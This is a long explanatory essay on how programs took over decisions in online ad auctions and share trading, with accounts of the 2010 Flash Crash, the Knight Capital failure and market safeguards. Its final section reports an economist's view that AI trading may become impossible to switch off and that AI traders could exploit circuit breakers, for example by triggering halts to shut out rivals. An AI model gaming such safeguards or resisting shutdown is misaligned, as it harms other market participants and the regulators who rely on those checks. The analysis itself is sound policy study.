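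At first, each SSP supplied its own code, which could take around a second to load and held up the rest of the page. SSPs had little reason to speed it up, because a longer wait brought in more bids. Engineers at AppNexus, an SSP, wrote a program that contacted all the SSPs at once, which became Prebid. They published its code so that competitors could check that it did not favour AppNexus. Pachilakis (2019) found header bidding on about 14% of 35,000 popular websites, where the median delay could be up to three times as long as with the older method. By 2023 all the big publishers that MacKenzie and colleagues interviewed were using header bidding heavily.

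Header bidding puts auctions inside an auction, so the highest bidder can lose under second-price rules. Suppose one supply-side platform (SSP) receives bids of $4 and $1 and forwards the second price, $1. Another receives bids of $2.50 and $2 and forwards $2. The $2.50 bidder wins, even though someone else bid $4. If both SSPs forward their highest bid and charge that amount, the $4 bidder wins.

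The method also multiplies auctions. Brian O'Kelley, a co-founder of AppNexus, told MacKenzie and colleagues that one ad view can easily set off several dozen auctions, and in extreme cases as many as a thousand, although only around 40 DSPs are likely to bid on a large scale. Because of this duplication, totals like the roughly two trillion auctions a day in MacKenzie and Caliskan's *Inside Digital Advertising* (2025) do not equal the number of ad views.

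Google responded with its own system, which Google's *Bring more bids to the auction with Open Bidding* describes as a single first-price auction on Google's servers in which other exchanges can take part. Most publishers also kept Google's ad server. In 2019 Google changed it so that they could no longer set a higher minimum price for Google's exchange than for other buyers. Publishers protested angrily at a meeting in New York, but the change went ahead, and one of those present told the researchers "we are stuck on this ad server". Nearly all the interviewees on this subject supported header bidding, and the researchers had little access to Google's side. Still, the episode shows that people can lose a decision at the limits level to other people, since staff at Google took away publishers' choice to set those higher minimum prices.

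### Spending a budget toward a target

An advertiser has to decide how to spend its budget over time as well as how much to bid for each view. Suppose the shoe company has $1,000 for one day, enough to buy 250,000 views at $4 per thousand. If 10 million suitable views become available, spread evenly over the day, and the company's program wins every auction, it will spend the whole budget in 36 minutes.

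Budget pacing prevents this. With one method, throttling, the program enters only a random share of the auctions, in this case one in 40. That spreads the spending but ignores price. A better method is to lower all the bids, so that the program buys the views that are cheap relative to their value. Suppose another dollar in the budget would bring in $2 of sales. The program should then buy only views that return at least $2 per dollar spent, so in a second-price auction it bids half of what each view is worth, or $2 for a $4 view.

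Nobody knows the right fraction in advance, because it depends on the day's traffic and the other bidders. The program compares its spending with a schedule, perhaps every 15 minutes, and raises its bids if it is behind or lowers them if it is ahead. Chen's book applies standard methods from control engineering to this task, including the kind of controller that keeps an industrial oven at a set temperature.

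Advertisers used to submit detailed bids, such as one for each group of search keywords. With automatic bidding, they submit a goal and some limits instead, and a program sets the bid in each auction (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, 2024). The shoe company might request as many sales as possible for $1,000, at an average advertising cost of no more than $40 per sale. The program may belong to the ad platform or to another company.

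In *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023), advertisers judge the total result of many auctions rather than each one, but a total can hide a bad bargain. Suppose each sale is worth $40 to a company, which tells its bidding program to maximise sales, not profit, while keeping the average advertising cost per sale to $40. The program finds ten sales that cost $20 each in advertising and ten more that cost $60 each. It has met its target, but the company loses $200 on the expensive sales, which cancels out its profit on the cheaper ones. Staff who look only at the average would have no reason to change the instruction.

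### Campaigns that the platform runs

Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+ extend automation beyond bidding to most of the campaign. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, images and text. The platform's software chooses who sees the ads and where, sets the bids, moves money between parts of the campaign and assembles the ads. It can show ads to people outside the audience the advertiser describes, though limits such as location still apply. In 2025 Google introduced AI Max for search campaigns, which can match ads to searches the advertiser never listed and write new ad text. Meta also offers tools that generate new versions of an advertiser's images and text. These tools work inside one company's ad system, unlike a language-model agent that could pursue a general business goal.

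| Level | Bids set by hand | Automatic bidding | Campaign run by the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and capital | Advertiser | Advertiser | Advertiser |
| Strategy | Staff choose audience, ads and bids | Staff choose audience and ads; a program chooses bids | A program chooses bids and placements, and much of the audience and ad content |
| Limits | Staff set the budget and highest bid | Staff set the budget and target cost | Staff set the total budget and exclusions; a program divides the money |
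| Single transaction | Program | Program | Program |
| Halting or reversal | Staff can pause the campaign | Staff can pause the campaign | Staff can pause the campaign |

The row for the single transaction is the same in all three columns. Even when staff set every bid by hand, a program entered the bids in the auctions and picked the winners. Recent automation has mostly changed the strategy level and has started to affect how limits work. Checking only whether a person approves each ad sale would not reveal this change.

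Staff can still stop a campaign at any time, but when the platform runs it, they have less basis for deciding whether to. They often rely on the platform's own reports to judge whether the campaign is working, and they may not know which audience or wording produced the result.

### How selling attention differs from trading shares

Early explanations of ad exchanges often compared them to electronic financial markets. The programs that buy and sell are similar in both, but MacKenzie and colleagues argue that the comparison mostly fails beyond that. Speed is one difference. A trading program can profit from being a microsecond ahead, whereas an ad bidder that answers in 20 milliseconds has no advantage over one that answers in 90, as long as both meet the deadline. In this respect, ad exchanges already work much like the frequent batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed for shares.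 Companies in the ad market fight instead over whose software collects the bids and who holds the data about readers.

Ad exchanges sell a person's momentary attention, which nobody can store. As one of MacKenzie's interviewees put it, "if it doesn't get filled it goes away". A slot can be resold only before the ad appears. Early ad networks bought leftover slots cheaply and resold them to advertisers for more, and today one exchange can bid in another's auction on behalf of its own buyers. Every such chain must end with an ad on a screen, so ad sales, unlike share trades, need new views, whether from readers or from fraudulent software that imitates them.

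A shareholder who sells has chosen to do so and receives the money, whereas in an ad auction the publisher receives the money and the reader gets the article. Readers can refuse tracking, block ads or leave the page, but they have no say at any of the five levels at which people run the campaign.

In the ad market, one company can also run the auction and act for both the buyer and the seller. A stock exchange does not normally choose orders for both sides. Google's ad server works for publishers, its exchange runs auctions, and its buying tools bid for advertisers. On their own services, Google, Meta and LinkedIn do all three jobs in a single system. Publishers want high prices and advertisers want low ones, yet both may depend on the same company. That conflict has led to competition lawsuits in the United States and Europe. Automatic bidding increases the conflict, because a platform that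 already sets the rules for turning bids into prices can then also set the bids.

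## What transaction volumes do and do not show

The second premise is that the volume of machine-made transactions is evidence that people have already handed over a great deal. The volume is large. The *2026 Industry Snapshot* from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, gives a daily average of 111.9 million trades in US-listed shares in 2025, worth $828.1 billion. *The Biggest Data Breach*, a 2022 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, counts 294 billion real-time bidding (RTB) ad broadcasts a day about people in the United States and 197 billion about people in Europe.

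These figures count quite different things. Five measures need separating:

- **Messages:** everything the programs send one another, including orders they later cancel and requests that attract no bid.
- **Completed transactions:** the trades and ad sales that go through.
- **Gross value:** the sum of the prices paid.
- **Intermediaries' revenue:** what market makers, exchanges and ad platforms keep.
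- **Discretion:** how much the outcome would change if the program chose otherwise.

The premise is really about discretion, which is the hardest of the five to put a number on.

### Messages

American regulators' Consolidated Audit Trail tracks every order in shares and options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price). It logs when an order arrives, moves to another venue, changes, trades or gets cancelled. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports 154 trillion such events in 2024 (roughly 611 billion per trading day), about ten times what the system's designers expected in 2016. FINRA's figures for the same year add up to about 87 million completed trades a day in shares and options, so the system recorded some 7,000 events for every trade.

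The gap between quotes and trades is widest in options. SEC staff counted a median of 243.8 billion options quotes a day in March 2025, up from 8.8 billion in January 2017, while FINRA reports 8.4 million options trades a day for 2025. There are therefore about 29,000 quotes for each trade. One company can have hundreds of different options, and when its share price moves by a cent, market makers' programs update their quotes for many of them. When a program replaces one of those quotes with another a cent lower, people don't lose control over anything.

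Bid requests multiply in a similar way. Suppose the publisher in the opening example offers its ad slot through 8 supply-side platforms (SSPs), and each SSP sends a request to 30 demand-side platforms (DSPs). The slot then generates 240 requests, each carrying data about the reader, and one sale for perhaps a third of a cent.

ICCL warns that its figures count broadcasts rather than ads shown. They come from an industry source that ICCL keeps confidential, and it considers them low because they leave out Facebook and Amazon. They work out at 747 broadcasts a day for the average American. How many ads that represents depends on whether a request sent to 30 bidders counts as one broadcast or 30. The ad slot in the example produces 8 such requests, so 747 broadcasts correspond to about 93 ads if each request counts once, or about 3 if every copy counts. Three ads a day seems far too few, so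 the first reading is more likely, though the number of SSPs in the example is only a guess.

Broadcast counts are also a poor guide to a company's importance in the market. ICCL calls Google the biggest RTB company, yet attributes only 10% of American broadcasts to it. BidSwitch accounts for 14%, but it relays requests between other companies' selling and buying systems, so an ad view that passes through it can be counted twice.

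Ad-technology companies report daily bid requests ranging from hundreds of billions to more than ten trillion. These counts measure different things, and none is a settled total for the industry. A demand-side platform (DSP) counts the requests it receives, and a supply-side platform (SSP) counts those it sends. Some totals cover the world and others one region. Because of header bidding, many totals also include the same ad view several times.

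### One change of investor, four trades

Completed trades are a better measure than messages, but they also overstate how much happens. Suppose one investor sells 100 shares to a market maker at $100.00. The market maker sells them to a second at $100.01, the second to a third at $100.02, and the third to another investor at $100.03. In the 2010 flash crash, fast traders resold to one another in much this way. Here is the chain next to the ad view:

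| Measure | Shares passing through three market makers | One ad view |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | At least one order from each side of each trade, usually many more | 240 requests, plus the bids |
| Completed transactions | 4 trades, 1 change of investor | 1 sale |
| Gross value | $40,006 | About a third of a cent |
| Intermediaries' revenue | $3 | Part of that third of a cent |
| Discretion | Who stands in the middle, and a few cents per share | Which company's ad the reader sees |

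If a single market maker had bought at $100.00 and sold at $100.03, there would have been two trades worth $20,003 in total. The investors would have paid and received the same amounts, but the volume would have been half as large.

FINRA's data allow a rough estimate of how long such chains are. In 2025, trading firms' own accounts, including those of market makers, made up about half of the dollar volume in listed shares, and customers' accounts made up the other half. If FINRA counts both the buyer's and the seller's account in each trade, customers are on half of all the sides. Each transfer from one investor to another needs one customer who sells and one who buys, so the $828 billion of daily trading includes about $414 billion in such transfers. This is consistent with an average of one market maker between the two investors. If there were always three, trading firms would be on 75%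 of the sides.

This estimate is crude because trading firms also invest for themselves, and some fast traders probably appear in the data as another broker's customers. But it suggests that resale accounts for about half of the value traded, and we can't support the premise by counting all of it as business that people used to conduct and no longer do.

The number of trades can also grow because programs cut orders into smaller pieces. Between 2022 and 2025, the daily number of trades rose by 58% but their value rose by only 35%, as the average trade shrank from about $8,600 to $7,400. If the pension fund's program bought its 50,000 shares in lots of 50 instead of 100, it would make 1,000 trades instead of 500, without anyone having delegated anything more. Large counts also make mistakes hard to notice. *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*, by FINRA's chief economist (Sokobin,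 2026), gives the daily number of trades as nearly 112 billion, which would make the average trade worth about $7. The report's own table gives 112 million.

### Gross value

Trading value rises and falls with events. It reached a record $1.29 trillion a day in June 2026, on volume of 23.38 billion shares a day, according to *US Securities Volumes* (2026), a monthly summary from the American brokerage Rosenblatt. Rosenblatt attributes the record partly to two dates, one when several types of derivatives expired together and another when the Russell share indexes changed their membership, so funds that copy those indexes had to trade. Whoever wrote the index rules had most of the discretion over that second burst of trading.

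The third cause was a surge in trading of shares priced below a dollar. These made up 12.9% of the shares traded in June, or about 3 billion a day, but at most about $3 billion of the daily value, less than a quarter of 1%. SIFMA's *Research Quarterly Equity and Related 2Q26* (2026), from the securities industry's trade association, puts the average for the whole second quarter at 20.2 billion shares a day, also a record. Rosenblatt put August volume at 16.38 billion shares a day, 30% below June, although nobody had taken decisions back from the programs in between.

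Even careful sources can disagree about the dollar value of trading. For 2025, Rosenblatt reports about 17.6 billion shares a day and values them at $824 billion, close to FINRA's figure. *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026), from the exchange group Cboe, reports about the same number of shares but values them at $1.1 trillion.

### How much of the trading is automated

Published figures for automated trading's share of the market differ mainly because they use different definitions. Gensler (2013), chair of the CFTC, which regulates the American futures market, put electronic trading at over 91% of that market in *Chairman Gary Gensler’s Statement of Support*. Electronic trading includes orders that a person places by clicking "buy" on a screen. Two years later his successor, Massad, wrote in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading* that more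 than 70% of trading had become automated. People placing orders on screens probably account for most of the difference between the two figures.

HFT is a still narrower category and has no legal definition. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) cites estimates of roughly 55% of share volume in the United States and 40% in Europe. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* gives a range of 24% to 43% for Europe. Such a wide range is to be expected because a study can count either everything that specialist HFT firms trade or every order that behaves like HFT, whoever sends it. Only the second method would count a bank's program that replaces its orders every few milliseconds.

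Estimates of high-frequency trading (HFT) also depend on whether they count shares or trades. WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* cites both an estimate of 51% of shares traded and a newspaper's figure of 70% of trades. Both could be right if HFT firms trade in smaller lots than everyone else.

Most of these numbers are about a decade old or older. In 2026 the SEC gives no percentage, writing only that the vast majority of securities transactions occur electronically and at high speed. The research firm Coalition Greenwich has a figure newer than most of these numbers: traders at investment firms send nearly 40% of their business through execution algorithms. That covers only what they hand to an algorithm themselves. Much of the rest goes to brokers, who may well use algorithms to carry it out, so this seemingly low figure is compatible with ESMA's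 view that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception.

Estimates of how much trading small investors do vary even more, which makes it hard to say how much of the volume serves final demand:

| Source | Small investors' share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | About 10% | Dollar volume in individuals' accounts, 2025 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by SIFMA | 21% | Share trading volume, 2025 |
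| MEMX, an exchange | 30–37% | Daily volume, mostly inferred from the firms that fill small investors' orders |

SIFMA's *Monthly Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends* (2026) includes the Bloomberg Intelligence figure, and MEMX's *Retail Trading Insights* includes the highest one. Small investors like low-priced stocks, so they account for more of the share volume than of the dollar volume. There may also be some double counting. When a small investor buys from a market maker, MEMX's method seems to treat the whole trade as the investor's, whereas FINRA's categories assign only one of the two sides to an individual.

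### Revenue compared with GDP

US-listed shares worth about $207 trillion changed hands in 2025, nearly seven times American GDP. The comparison means very little because GDP counts newly produced goods and services. A pension fund that pays $5 million for shares has exchanged cash for something worth $5 million. Only the fees that intermediaries charge for arranging the exchange resemble production.

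Most large market makers are private companies, so their total revenue from American shares has to be estimated. In the order book from the section on trading, Firm A earned $2 by buying and selling 100 shares at around $100, which is 1 cent for every $100 traded. At that rate, $207 trillion of trading would bring in $20.7 billion, or about 0.07% of GDP. Real margins vary a lot between large and small companies, but even if the average were five times as high, revenue would be about 0.35% of GDP.

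Market makers earn money from options too. In 2025, 14 large American brokers received $3 billion from trading firms for sending them customers' options orders, according to an analysis by the rating agency Moody's reported in Investment Executive. The trading firms presumably expected to earn more than that from the orders. Exchanges take comparatively little. The three biggest exchange groups each earn a few hundred million dollars a year in net revenue from share trading, according to SIFMA.

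For advertising, ICCL cites programmatic spending of $91 billion in the United States in 2021 and $26 billion in Europe in 2019, and adds the two to describe a $117 billion industry. The American figure, about 0.4% of US GDP in 2021, was a forecast from a 2020 trade publication. Because programmatic spending includes preset deals, both figures are upper estimates for RTB. This money is an expense for the advertiser, unlike the price of a share, and is divided between publishers and platforms.

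### What a program could have changed

The pension fund example shows that the number of trades can be a poor measure of how much discretion a program has. People made one decision, to put $5 million into one company, and the program carried it out in 500 trades. Unless the price moved in the meantime, the program's choices between buying at once and waiting were worth about $1,000 in all, or 0.02% of the purchase.

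A single market-making program has even less discretion. If Firm A's program had not offered its 100 shares at $100.02, the buyer would have bought from Firm B at the same price. But if every market maker's program withdraws at once, the buyer has nobody to trade with. Together, the programs can have a great deal of discretion even when each has almost none, and adding up individual trades will not reveal it.

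Small choices can also add up when one model makes all of them. Suppose a bidding model undervalues older readers by 20%. The error changes each bid by only a fraction of a cent, but it changes who sees the campaign. Someone at the shoe company who knew about it would call it a strategic decision. In the platform-run campaigns described in the previous section, programs took over much of the choice of audience and wording without requiring more auctions. Delegation and transaction volume can therefore each grow without the other.

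Employment figures are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Daily trades rose 58% between 2022 and 2025, while the number of people registered with FINRA to work for brokers rose 3%, to 639,723. Most of them advise customers and sell investments, which is work at the levels of purpose and strategy. The total does not show how many traders lost their jobs earlier, when programs took over individual transactions.

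### Influence beyond revenue

A market can be a tiny part of GDP and still influence the rest of the economy. Share prices do this because the latest trade sets the value of all the shares that did not trade. If a company has a billion shares and 100 of them sell at $101 instead of $100, its market value rises by $1 billion. Takeover bidders, lenders and the boards that set executives' pay all consider that price. It also affects what the company can build. To raise $500 million, the company has to issue 5 million new shares at $100 but 6.25 million at $80, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the business. FINRA received 1,612 filings for public offerings in 2025.

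This argument is good for share prices in general but weaker for the fastest programs. To change whether a company builds a factory, a program would have to keep the company's share price too high or too low for the months that the decision takes. HFT firms compete to profit first from news and hold few positions overnight, so they have little influence on the price months later. Investors who keep shares for years have much more influence, and they trade rarely. If learned models came to choose those long-term holdings, people would have delegated an important decision, and trading volume might even fall.

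The corresponding argument about advertising seems stronger. Ad auctions direct readers' attention and pay for much of the free web, and publishers depend on the sum of many tiny bids. Suppose people who read war reporting seldom buy anything straight afterwards, and bidding models trained on that pattern offer half as much for those views. The difference in each auction is perhaps a sixth of a cent, but the publisher's auction income from war reporting falls by half. Editors still decide what to publish, but they now have a financial reason to cover something else, even if nobody at the advertisers or platforms intended this. In share trading, a slower investor has a reason to correct a mistaken price, but nobody has a similar reason to replace the publisher's lost income.

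## Sudden failures in automated trading and how they were stopped

On 6 May 2010, many market makers' programs withdrew from the American share market within a few minutes of one another, and some investors sold shares in well-known companies for one cent each. Regulators investigated the events of that afternoon and the near-collapse of a trading firm in 2012. Both investigations were detailed enough to show which decisions people still made and whether they could act on them in time.

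### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The fullest account of the flash crash is a joint report by SEC and CFTC staff, released on 30 September 2010 and listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's chronology at length. The report centres on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, which trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

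Share prices had already fallen that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against further losses. Its staff used an execution algorithm whose main instruction was to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. They set no minimum price or duration. According to the joint report, the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

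A 9% rule is safe only if high volume means there are many willing buyers. Over the previous three days, about 5,900 contracts were traded per minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and finished in two hours and twenty minutes. On 6 May it finished in about 20 minutes because volume was several times higher.

The first buyers included HFT firms, long-term investors and arbitrage programs. The arbitrage programs bought E-minis in Chicago and sold the corresponding shares in New York, which spread the fall to the stock market. The HFT firms, which keep only small positions, began selling what they had bought at about 2:41 and were soon trading mostly with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The joint report compares this to a game of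 hot potato. Every resale counted as volume, and the fund company's program responded to higher volume by selling faster.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the program still had about 40,000 to sell. Then the CME's computers paused trading for five seconds.

The CME's system triggered the pause when a chain of stop orders would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent. A stop order becomes an order to sell once the price falls to a set level, so one such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed. The price steadied and began to rise, even though the fund company's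 program kept selling until about 2:51. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started.

The CME's preset rule took effect automatically. With only one case, we can't rule out that the price would have turned anyway, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Many individual shares had their worst minutes after the futures had begun to recover. Market makers had set their programs to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risk. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many paused at once that the order books emptied. Some of the remaining orders were stub quotes, placeholder prices such as one cent that market makers posted only to meet their duty to quote. Small investors' stop orders then triggered sales at whatever prices were left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place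 at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

The exchanges and FINRA cancelled those trades afterwards. They chose the 60% threshold after the event, which could leave firms with unexpected losses. Suppose a firm's program bought 100 shares of a $40 company at $5 and resold them at $30 a minute later. The purchase would be cancelled because its price was more than 60% below $40, but the sale would stand, so the firm would have to deliver 100 shares it no longer had. Buying them at $40 would turn a $2,500 profit into a $1,000 loss. The joint report warns that uncertainty about cancellation makes firms less willing to trade in a crisis, when the market most needs buyers.

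### Did high-frequency trading cause it?

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether HFT firms behaved differently during the crash. They had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the buyer's and seller's accounts, of which there were more than 15,000 in total. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but never built up a large position, and classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These accounted for about 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

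The researchers then compared changes in these accounts' holdings with changes in price, second by second. On the three earlier days, the high-frequency accounts tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, the opposite of what a traditional market maker does. While prices collapsed on 6 May, this relationship stayed statistically the same for the high-frequency accounts but changed for the slower market makers.

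HFT firms therefore didn't suddenly change how they traded. They may still have made the fall worse, because their normal behaviour may be harmful when buyers are scarce. On the earlier days, these accounts made about 34% of sales that hit a standing bid, but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts traded before the price dropped. On most days, this mainly costs slower firms money. On 6 May, shortly before the pause, the high-frequency accounts quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further.

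They could not have absorbed the selling in any case. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, while during the fall long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Arbitrage traders bought most of the difference.

The researchers make no causal claim from the statistical test, because prices and holdings affect each other. The fall also lasted only 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change in behaviour. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report drew on an early version of their paper, so the two accounts support each other less than two independent ones would.

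CME objected to the blame placed on the fund company. It said the orders were legitimate and that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts and less than 9% of trading while the orders were going out. But total volume greatly overstated lasting demand, because so much of it was resale. By the time of the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, slightly more than the whole gap between long-term sellers and long-term buyers.

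### The trader in London

Five years later, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao with contributing to the conditions that led to the crash. Sarao, who traded from London, had commissioned a program that he switched on and off with a mouse click. It placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that other traders could see them but almost never buy from them. Placing fake orders like these is called spoofing. Many trading programs estimate supply and demand from the order book, so fake sell orders can push the price down.

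Sarao admitted the charges in a settlement with the CFTC. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), his program ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time that day, with orders worth $170 million to over $200 million. For the last two hours, his orders made up 20–29% of all the sell orders in the book, and when he switched the program off, they nearly equalled all the buy orders combined. He kept placing and cancelling large orders by hand until 2:45. He also pleaded guilty to two criminal charges, and the CFTC (2016) sought more than $38 million from him.

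The court found that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, but it did not find that he caused the crash. His role appears modest from the court's own figures. His program had been off for more than five minutes when futures trading paused. He used it 3,653 times over the years, and while it was active, the price fell on average by slightly more than one price step, or about 0.025%. Still, for more than two hours one person had distorted the information that other firms' programs relied on, and regulators took five years to charge him.

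### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Unlike the Flash Crash, in which no single firm's program had obviously gone wrong, the failure at Knight Capital came from the firm's own program, which it couldn't turn off. Knight was a broker and market maker involved in about a tenth of trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in close detail.

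On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was to start a new scheme for small investors' orders. To take part, Knight updated its order router, the program that split up customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a yes-or-no marker that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 staff moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test Power Peg again. In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

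From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server applied the old function to customers' orders. It kept sending new orders for each one because it received no signal that the customer's order was complete. From 212 small orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

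Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second, which was too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce the limit, though a single automatic check could have done so.

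Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system before diagnosing it. The company lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute, and merged with a competitor, GETCO, the following year.

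Knight had an earlier warning from a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and a checklist, but did not ask whether its other programs could send wrong orders.

### The Treasury market in 2014, and crashes too fast to see

Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and recovered without a trading halt. This was a very large swing for what may be the world's most heavily traded bond market. A joint staff report by five US agencies the next year found no single cause. HFT firms kept trading throughout but offered smaller amounts, while banks widened their spreads or briefly stopped quoting.

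Smaller episodes are far more common. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) found 18,520 in American share prices from 2006 to early 2011. They counted moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, made up of at least ten price changes in a row in the same direction. The sizes of the longer events followed a regular statistical pattern, which broke down for events shorter than about a second, roughly the time a person needs to notice danger and react. Johnson and colleagues conclude that markets work differently at these speeds, with only machines taking part and crowds of programs with similar strategies making the same move.

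Golub, Keane and Poon had already offered a simpler explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), while an early draft of that work was circulating. They blamed market rules, especially those for a type of order that tells an exchange to trade at once without checking prices elsewhere. A trader who sends a large order of this kind can use up every bid on one exchange, across ten or more price levels, in a few thousandths of a second. That would meet the definition of a crash even if a person had sent the order and no crowd of programs was involved.

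The price data show these events but not who traded, so they cannot confirm the crowd explanation, which rests on a model. Golub and colleagues' account needs fewer assumptions to explain the many crashes that start with such an order. Which explanation is right matters for the remedy, because exchanges can change a rule about one type of order much more easily than they can make firms' strategies differ.

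### What the safeguards give back to people

Each safeguard returns a decision to people at one of the five levels, though often a program has to carry it out.

| Safeguard | Level restored | Who acts at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide pause | Halting | Exchanges, at preset thresholds |
| Single-share price band and pause | Limits, then halting | Exchange's program |
| Checks under the Market Access Rule | Limits | Broker's program |
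| EU rules on algorithms | Strategy, limits and halting | Staff before launch, programs and staff afterwards |
| Kill switch | Halting | Staff, or a program at a preset threshold |
| Cancelled trades | Reversal | Exchange staff, afterwards |

American exchanges had rules for a market-wide pause long before 2010, but the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index within a day, and the index fell slightly less than that in the Flash Crash. The thresholds are now falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. Either of the first two stops trading for 15 minutes to give people time to think, and the third closes the market for the day. Exchanges paused trading under these rules four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and the market reopened each time.

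A trading pause for individual shares followed within months of the crash. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first version, which required all American exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. This version took effect only after a bad trade had happened. Exchanges later replaced it with price bands, which move with a share's average price over the past five minutes. No trade can take place outside the band, so a $40 share can no longer sell for one cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. But many pauses at once cause problems. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Arbitrage programs keep the prices of these funds in line with the shares they hold, which is hard to do when trading in either keeps stopping.

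The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Each year the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate that said only that the firm had "processes" for complying. In the first case under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was much smaller than the $460 million Knight lost, so fear of a similar loss has probably done more than the penalty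 to make firms install automatic limits.

European rules also cover the design of trading programs. Since 2018, MiFID II has required firms to test their algorithms before use, review them every year, and be able to cancel all their open orders at once. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, which is slow for a program but would have been a great improvement at Knight. Firms that use algorithms to make markets must also sign an agreement with the exchange to keep quoting for much of the day. Nobody had such a duty in the E-mini market in 2010. However, the European duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including extreme price swings across the market, so it may give little protection in a similar crash.

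Trade cancellations became more predictable after 2010 because traders could know the thresholds in advance. This helped the firms that had traded with Knight, since exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 shares and Knight had to bear the losses on the rest. Such rules reassure firms that buy in a falling market, but they leave a firm that made an honest mistake with most of its losses.

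### Can anyone still use the kill switch?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in August, Brunnermeier (2026) doubts that a kill switch for AI trading would be usable. Algorithmic market makers supply most of the liquidity, so cutting them off suddenly would leave other traders with half-finished hedges (trades meant to offset a risk), trigger demands for more collateral and remove most of the standing offers to buy. Once society depends on these programs, he argues, shutting them off is no longer a real option, because human traders could not take over the work. He compares this to switching off electronic payments and expecting cash to fill the gap.

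He thinks better of circuit breakers, which have helped to contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening. But AI traders might learn to exploit them, for instance by triggering a halt to shut out rivals or taking positions ahead of the auction that restarts trading. Other traders might also rush to sell before an expected halt and so trigger it, which economists call the magnet effect. His worry depends on AI traders understanding people better than people understand them, and neither the fund company's program nor Knight's router came close to that.

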